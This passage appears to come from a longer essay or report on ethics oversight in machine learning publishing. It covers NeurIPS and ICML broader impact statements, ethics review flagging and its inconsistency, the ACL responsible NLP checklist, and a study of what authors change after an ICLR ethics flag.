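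The guidance is also more specific than any that authors received in 2020. Authors should consider harm from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. This should help correct the tendency Liu and colleagues noticed for authors to think too much about malicious users and too little about well-meaning ones. To show where responsibility ends, NeurIPS explains that authors who improve image generators may need to mention deepfakes, but authors who propose a general method for training neural networks need not mention that it could help someone train a deepfake model faster.

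The rules are still not entirely consistent. On its guidelines page in April 2026, NeurIPS asked only about negative impacts, and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus" of the paper, and it made the justification optional. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) confirms that authors don't need a broader impacts section and that any discussion must fit within the page limit.

Researchers have hardly studied how authors answer the impact question. The closest work is *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), which reports a trial of an AI assistant that checked authors' answers before they submitted to NeurIPS 2024. Authors used it for 234 submissions. Only 78 responded to a survey afterwards, and most of them were positive about the assistant, but their opinions of it don't show how well they answered the impact question. Nobody seems to have tested whether a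 "yes" to question 10 leads to a serious discussion or to a single sentence. Since the answers are now public, such a study would be fairly easy.

Other conferences have adapted the checklist. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for several conferences on language processing, states in its *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* that it is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS version. It also expects authors to discuss possible societal impacts in the paper itself. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, starting with that year's EMNLP conference.

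### ICML's ready-made sentence

By early 2024, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required an impact statement in a separate section outside the page limit, and worded the requirement almost exactly as NeurIPS had in 2020. Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) quotes the text that ICML offered to authors with little to say, which states that their work has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

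NeurIPS had written a stock sentence for theorists, but using it meant denying any foreseeable consequence of their work. Almost anyone can use ICML's, because it lets authors acknowledge consequences without discussing them. But ICML warned authors to consider whether they had more to say, since the statement would be visible if someone later flagged the paper for ethics review. There seems to be no published figure for how many authors use ICML's sentence.

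### Are the statements worth writing?

Prunkl and colleagues thought impact statements could reveal problems before anyone builds a product, because researchers know the technical limits of their own work. Having to write about harm every year might also lead researchers to choose different projects. A large collection of statements could show policymakers where researchers agree and disagree about risks. Findings by Ashurst and colleagues offer some support for this last idea. Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety came up repeatedly in the statements, which makes it easier to notice what authors neglect.

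Prunkl and colleagues also warned that shallow statements could give readers a false sense of security and that authors might come to resent the whole subject. A separate section could also suggest that ethics can be added at the end. The UK's research funding agency dropped the separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project. If these risks are real, Hecht and colleagues were too quick to say that boilerplate is better than nothing, since a standard paragraph that reassures readers without informing them may be worse than no statement.

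The survey confirms the worry about resentment, at least for some researchers. One called the requirement a "bureaucratic constraint", and another described it as one more burden on overworked people. Their complaint is harder to dismiss because it is unclear whether the statements achieved anything.

Some respondents also felt unqualified to assess the impact of their work. Prunkl and colleagues sympathize, and compare the requirement to asking ethicists whether an efficient algorithm for fairness exists. Hullman, who worked on both the 2020 and 2021 studies of statements, finds the rule contradictory because, if the consequences of research are hard enough to need careful thought, people who have never considered them are unlikely to describe them well in a few sentences.

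Hullman proposes moving the discussion into the related-work section, where authors would cite existing criticism of similar technology. Authors already know how to cite related work, and they know that reviewers may object to a missing citation. They also tend to write that section early, when they might still change something. Nanayakkara, who read a draft, replied that impact rules assume authors are uniquely placed to comment on their own work before anyone uses it. Hullman partly accepts this, but thinks poor incentives and a lack of training matter more.

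A commenter on the post predicted that the change would make matters worse, because authors would look for any critical paper just before the deadline and copy the same few citations from one another, whatever their quality, while better and newer criticism went unread. The commenter argued that an empty statement at least wastes only time. This seems a fair objection to a rule that covers every paper, and Hullman concedes that a requirement on all authors may never produce the exchange with ethicists that risky work needs. Hullman doubts that the statements do much good at present but expects them to stay.

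The same reader asked what evidence there was that impact statements had changed anything, and proposed that NeurIPS excuse a random half of papers from the requirement and compare the results a year later. This would be practical, since NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process. Choosing what to compare would be difficult, because few harms from a paper would appear within a year. A better measure might be whether authors who had to write a statement added more safeguards when they released their code, or planned their next project differently.

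## Ethics review of submitted papers, and statements in journals

Authors can leave anything inconvenient out of an impact statement. Since 2020, NeurIPS reviewers have also been able to request an ethics reviewer, who has no part in the project and may work outside machine learning.

### From a flag to a decision

Ordinary reviewers who see an ethical problem in a paper tick a box on the review form and choose a category, such as privacy or discrimination. Area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers, can also raise a flag. Ethics reviewers then write a separate review and recommend changes, and the authors can reply before the conference decides.

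Ethics reviewers only advise. The NeurIPS (2026) call for volunteers describes the main reviews as "the sole decision-making process". The programme committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's Code of Ethics, but this is rare, and in past cases NeurIPS invited the authors to revise and resubmit. The conference doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish its ethics reviews. This protects authors from the effects of a mistaken flag, but makes the system hard to study.

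Ethics reviewers seem to have had more power in the 2020 pilot. Littman told VentureBeat that NeurIPS would accept a flagged paper only if the ethics reviewers assessed it positively. The organisers invited 22 reviewers and sent them only papers with strong technical reviews, of which there were 13, according to Prunkl and colleagues. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic dataset.

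NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) warned that papers could be rejected solely on ethical grounds, and the programme chairs gave "ethical considerations" as the reason for all four such rejections. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject papers on these grounds alone until 2021, which appears to be a mistake. They may have been thinking of the separate promise that no paper would be rejected solely because of its impact statement.

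*The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the chairs' account and points out that outsiders could not tell what criteria the chairs had used. The post accepts that a conference may reject work that breaks professional standards, but says this is hard to distinguish from rejecting a paper because reviewers dislike its questions or results.

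### Two committees, different flags

In 2021 NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and tried to get two ethics reviews for every flagged paper, whatever its chances of acceptance. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) says the aim was to educate authors rather than police them. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9 per cent. NeurIPS accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

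That year the conference also gave 882 papers to two independent committees, to see how much decisions depended on who was reading. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. If both had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 ÷ 882), and on three or more only about 2 per cent of the time, so the committees were probably reacting to something real in the papers. Even so, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13 per cent chance of being flagged by the other, which means that whether it got an ethics review depended heavily on which committee happened to read it.

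The ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often. For papers with two ethics reviews, percentages given by Bengio and colleagues imply that both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35 per cent and both found one in about 39 per cent. They therefore agreed on roughly three-quarters of these papers, compared with the half expected if they had answered randomly at the same rates. Choosing which papers to review seems to be a weaker step than the review itself.

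Some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them, such as for poorly presented results. Others missed papers that clearly needed attention. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, as well as papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues recommend running such a search every year. This would take little effort, but it can only find problems that someone already knows to look for.

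### Flags since 2021

The 2022 form let reviewers explain a flag only by choosing a category, and many didn't choose one. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, report 419 flagged papers in the main track, 115 of them without a category. Someone had to check all 115 by hand, and 103 had no apparent ethical issue. The separate datasets track had 81 flagged papers, 31 of them with confirmed issues. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four of these 31, but the track's own chairs made the decision.

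In 2023 reviewers had to name at least one area of concern. NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers, or 3.77 per cent of submissions, down from 4.37 per cent the year before. The ethics chairs were pleased that fewer dataset papers had been flagged and concluded that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That interpretation is generous, because having to name a concern may also discourage reviewers from flagging papers. The two annual reports also give different numbers of flagged dataset papers for 2022, 81 and 112. If 81 is correct, the number rose to 107 in 2023, although the rate still fell because submissions to that track had more than doubled.

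NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published flag counts for later years. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions but gives no figures for ethics review. At the 2023 main-track rate, reviewers would have flagged about 690 of them. If each flagged paper had two ethics reviewers and each ethics reviewer took five papers, the conference would have needed nearly 280 ethics reviewers.

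Conferences on language processing reduce this workload by checking flags first. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, anyone who flags a paper must justify the flag, and ethics chairs make an initial assessment before assigning a full review. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers for that year's main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) flagged 391 papers, but the chairs identified only 75 as needing a full ethics review.

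Under Rolling Review, authors get their reviews before choosing a conference, so they can take a criticised paper elsewhere. In 2024, the ethics committee recommended rejecting four papers. ACL received only one of these and rejected it. ACL also received seven papers with serious issues and accepted three of them, based on the authors' responses and the advice of senior area chairs.

The association's records of later decisions are patchy. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* lists two ethical rejections at EMNLP 2023, a large language-processing conference, but according to a note in the same row, the conference ultimately rejected no paper for ethical reasons. It lists 15 conditional acceptances for NAACL 2021, the North American conference, while the programme chairs counted seven in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021). At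 this year's European conference, the ethics chair met the programme chairs only after authors had received their decisions, and learned then that no papers had been conditionally accepted.

### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues read all 96 publicly available ethics reviews for NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. About 70 per cent of the reviews raised questions that needed ethical judgement, such as whether a voice-conversion tool might help racists harass people. Another 22 per cent noted that paperwork or a discussion of impacts was missing.

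The reviewers mostly asked for more text, recommending additions in 64 reviews and removals in only six. They asked authors to identify or discuss an issue in 49 reviews and to do something to reduce the harm in 26, though in some of those 26 they wanted only a fuller discussion of possible protections. In firmer requests, one reviewer wanted the authors to drop or replace experiments that predicted whether people were attractive, and another asked a team to stop using a dataset that its creators had withdrawn. The team agreed and explained that it had used the dataset because an earlier paper had.

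Some reviews raised ethical problems that were common to a whole field, not just the paper under review. One reviewer did not want to reject a paper for using two questionable image datasets, because the datasets were established and the reviewer felt a single team should not have to answer for them. This is fair to the team, but if every reviewer reasons this way, reviews will never make anyone stop using the datasets.

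Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and those who replied were always willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. This probably overstates how responsive authors are in general. The sample includes every accepted paper that had an ethics review but leaves out 215 rejected ones whose reviews are private. Across all the ethics reviews that year, Bengio and colleagues found that authors replied to only 31 per cent. Agreeing to a change is also easy while a paper is still under review, and NeurIPS checked whether authors had followed the advice only for papers it accepted conditionally.

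### What authors change after a rejection

*Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, 2022) called for more research on the effects of ethics review. The most informative study so far is *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026). It followed flagged papers after the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had rejected them or their authors had withdrawn them, when the original reviewers no longer had any influence over the authors. This was possible because ICLR publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

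The team collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference was also growing. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched a public index of publications for later versions, using titles, authors' surnames and terms from the abstracts. They then read 601 likely matches and kept the 446 they were confident came from the same project.

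For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. A new paragraph on limitations counted as a rhetorical change. To count as a change in the research, a revision had to affect the methods, such as data or evaluation, or the procedures, such as consent, oversight or data access.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
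| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 83 per cent of cases, the authors did not change the criticised methods and procedures. In the other 76 papers, they removed information that could identify people, added safety evaluations, obtained consent or IRB review, or changed who could use their data.

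Some of the 83 per cent of ICLR flags that led to no change in the research may have been unfounded. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue in about a third of the flagged papers they assessed. If a third of the ICLR flags were also unfounded, and none of those papers was among the 76, the share that led to a change in the research would still be low, at about 26 per cent of justified flags compared with 17 per cent of all flags.

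It is also unclear how many reviewers wanted the research to change. The ethics reviewers in Liu and colleagues' sample asked for discussion roughly twice as often as they asked for mitigation. If ICLR's reviewers were similar, many of the 153 teams that mainly changed their wording may have done what their reviewer asked. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can improve a paper, but do not count them as steering research. A more useful comparison would separate reviewers' requests for a new method from their requests for added text. It would also help to know how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection, since they may ignore much of that as well.

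The study misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect, so Nishi and colleagues say they may underestimate the influence of ethics review. They found later versions of only 24 per cent of the rejected or withdrawn papers, and nobody knows how many of the others the authors abandoned, or why. However, some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag. The sample also covers only ICLR. The team expects the same pattern at NeurIPS and ICML, which have a similar review cycle, though it may be more or less common there.

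To find out why authors made the changes they did, the researchers read the full review histories of 25 papers and invited an author of each to an interview. Authors often made concessions during the discussion with reviewers, while scores could still change, but left them out of the next version. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer gave the paper a higher score than the others did.

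Only three authors agreed to an interview. One said that peer review was "mostly to filter out papers" and described revisions such as extra tables and metrics. The second thought several of the concerns were fair but saw the main criticism as a matter of presentation. But that team also cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. Three people can't represent thousands of researchers, but the results of the 2021 consistency test lend some support to the third author's comparison, at least for flags.

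### Making a flag follow the paper

Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a paper to tell the new conference, in confidence, if an earlier one flagged it for an ethical concern. Authors would name the category of the concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the issue. The new technical reviewers would not see the earlier reviews or scores, or learn which conference had rejected the paper.

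In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS required authors to declare whether another venue had rejected their paper in the previous 12 months and to summarise what they had changed. A declaration about ethics flags would be a small addition to this requirement, but it would rely on authors' honesty. A conference could check a paper's history at ICLR, where reviews are public, but NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. Authors would also have to declare unfounded flags, so someone like ACL's ethics chairs should probably screen flags first.

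The team also proposes requiring authors to submit their plans for an ethics check before submitting a full paper. Like Stanford's ESR, the check would come early enough to affect the research. But grant applicants already have to write a proposal, whereas many AI researchers would have to commit to a conference months before they know whether the project works.

Conditional acceptance needs neither reform, because the conference can check the changes before it publishes the paper. ICLR (2023) experimented with it but used it for only five papers. But it works only for papers that are good enough to accept, and it would not have applied to most authors in Nishi and colleagues' sample.

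### Declarations and discussions in print

Journals and conferences also print two kinds of ethics statements with their articles. The first is a declaration of compliance, which reports facts such as IRB approval and participants' consent. The second is a discussion of societal consequences, which involves judgement about what other people may do with the results. A team that trains a face-recognition model on public photographs may have no approval or consent to report but still have many possible consequences to discuss.

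Publishers have more experience with compliance. After the outcry over the Facebook–Cornell study of users' moods, the journal *PNAS* added an editorial expression of concern to the article. In 2015, the networking conference SIGCOMM published a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge or consent. Prunkl and colleagues recount that the programme committee debated the paper at length, then printed a statement about the ethical controversy at the top. Both controversies concerned how researchers had treated the people they studied, and readers at least learned of the dispute.

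Journals differ in how far they go beyond compliance. Nature Portfolio journals require papers on research with human participants to name the committee that approved the work and to confirm informed consent. On the life sciences reporting form, authors also state whether misuse of the work could threaten, for example, public health or national security. The template for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has an optional broader impact section, and reviewers can say that a paper needs one. Making the section optional spares theorists from writing filler, but it relies on reviewers to notice problems, which was the weakest part of the NeurIPS process.

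In the checklists that EMNLP published with its 2025 papers, authors must say both whether they obtained ethics approval for work with participants and whether they discuss potential risks. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They found that 53 per cent of authors dismissed potential risks or social impacts. They judged 44.9 per cent of the explanations for answering "no", which were very short or empty, to be poor or in bad faith, and found logical contradictions in 6 per cent of the checklists.

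Some of the 53 per cent may have been right, since a better way of splitting sentences into words is unlikely to hurt anyone. The empty explanations are harder to excuse. Jinnath and Zhao propose a minimum word count. This would get rid of blank answers but could easily produce longer boilerplate. They also want closer scrutiny of the answers about risk, which seems more promising but would take a lot of work. In 2021, NeurIPS's ethics reviewers found that they could not judge from the checklist alone whether authors had thought about a problem, and had to read the whole paper.
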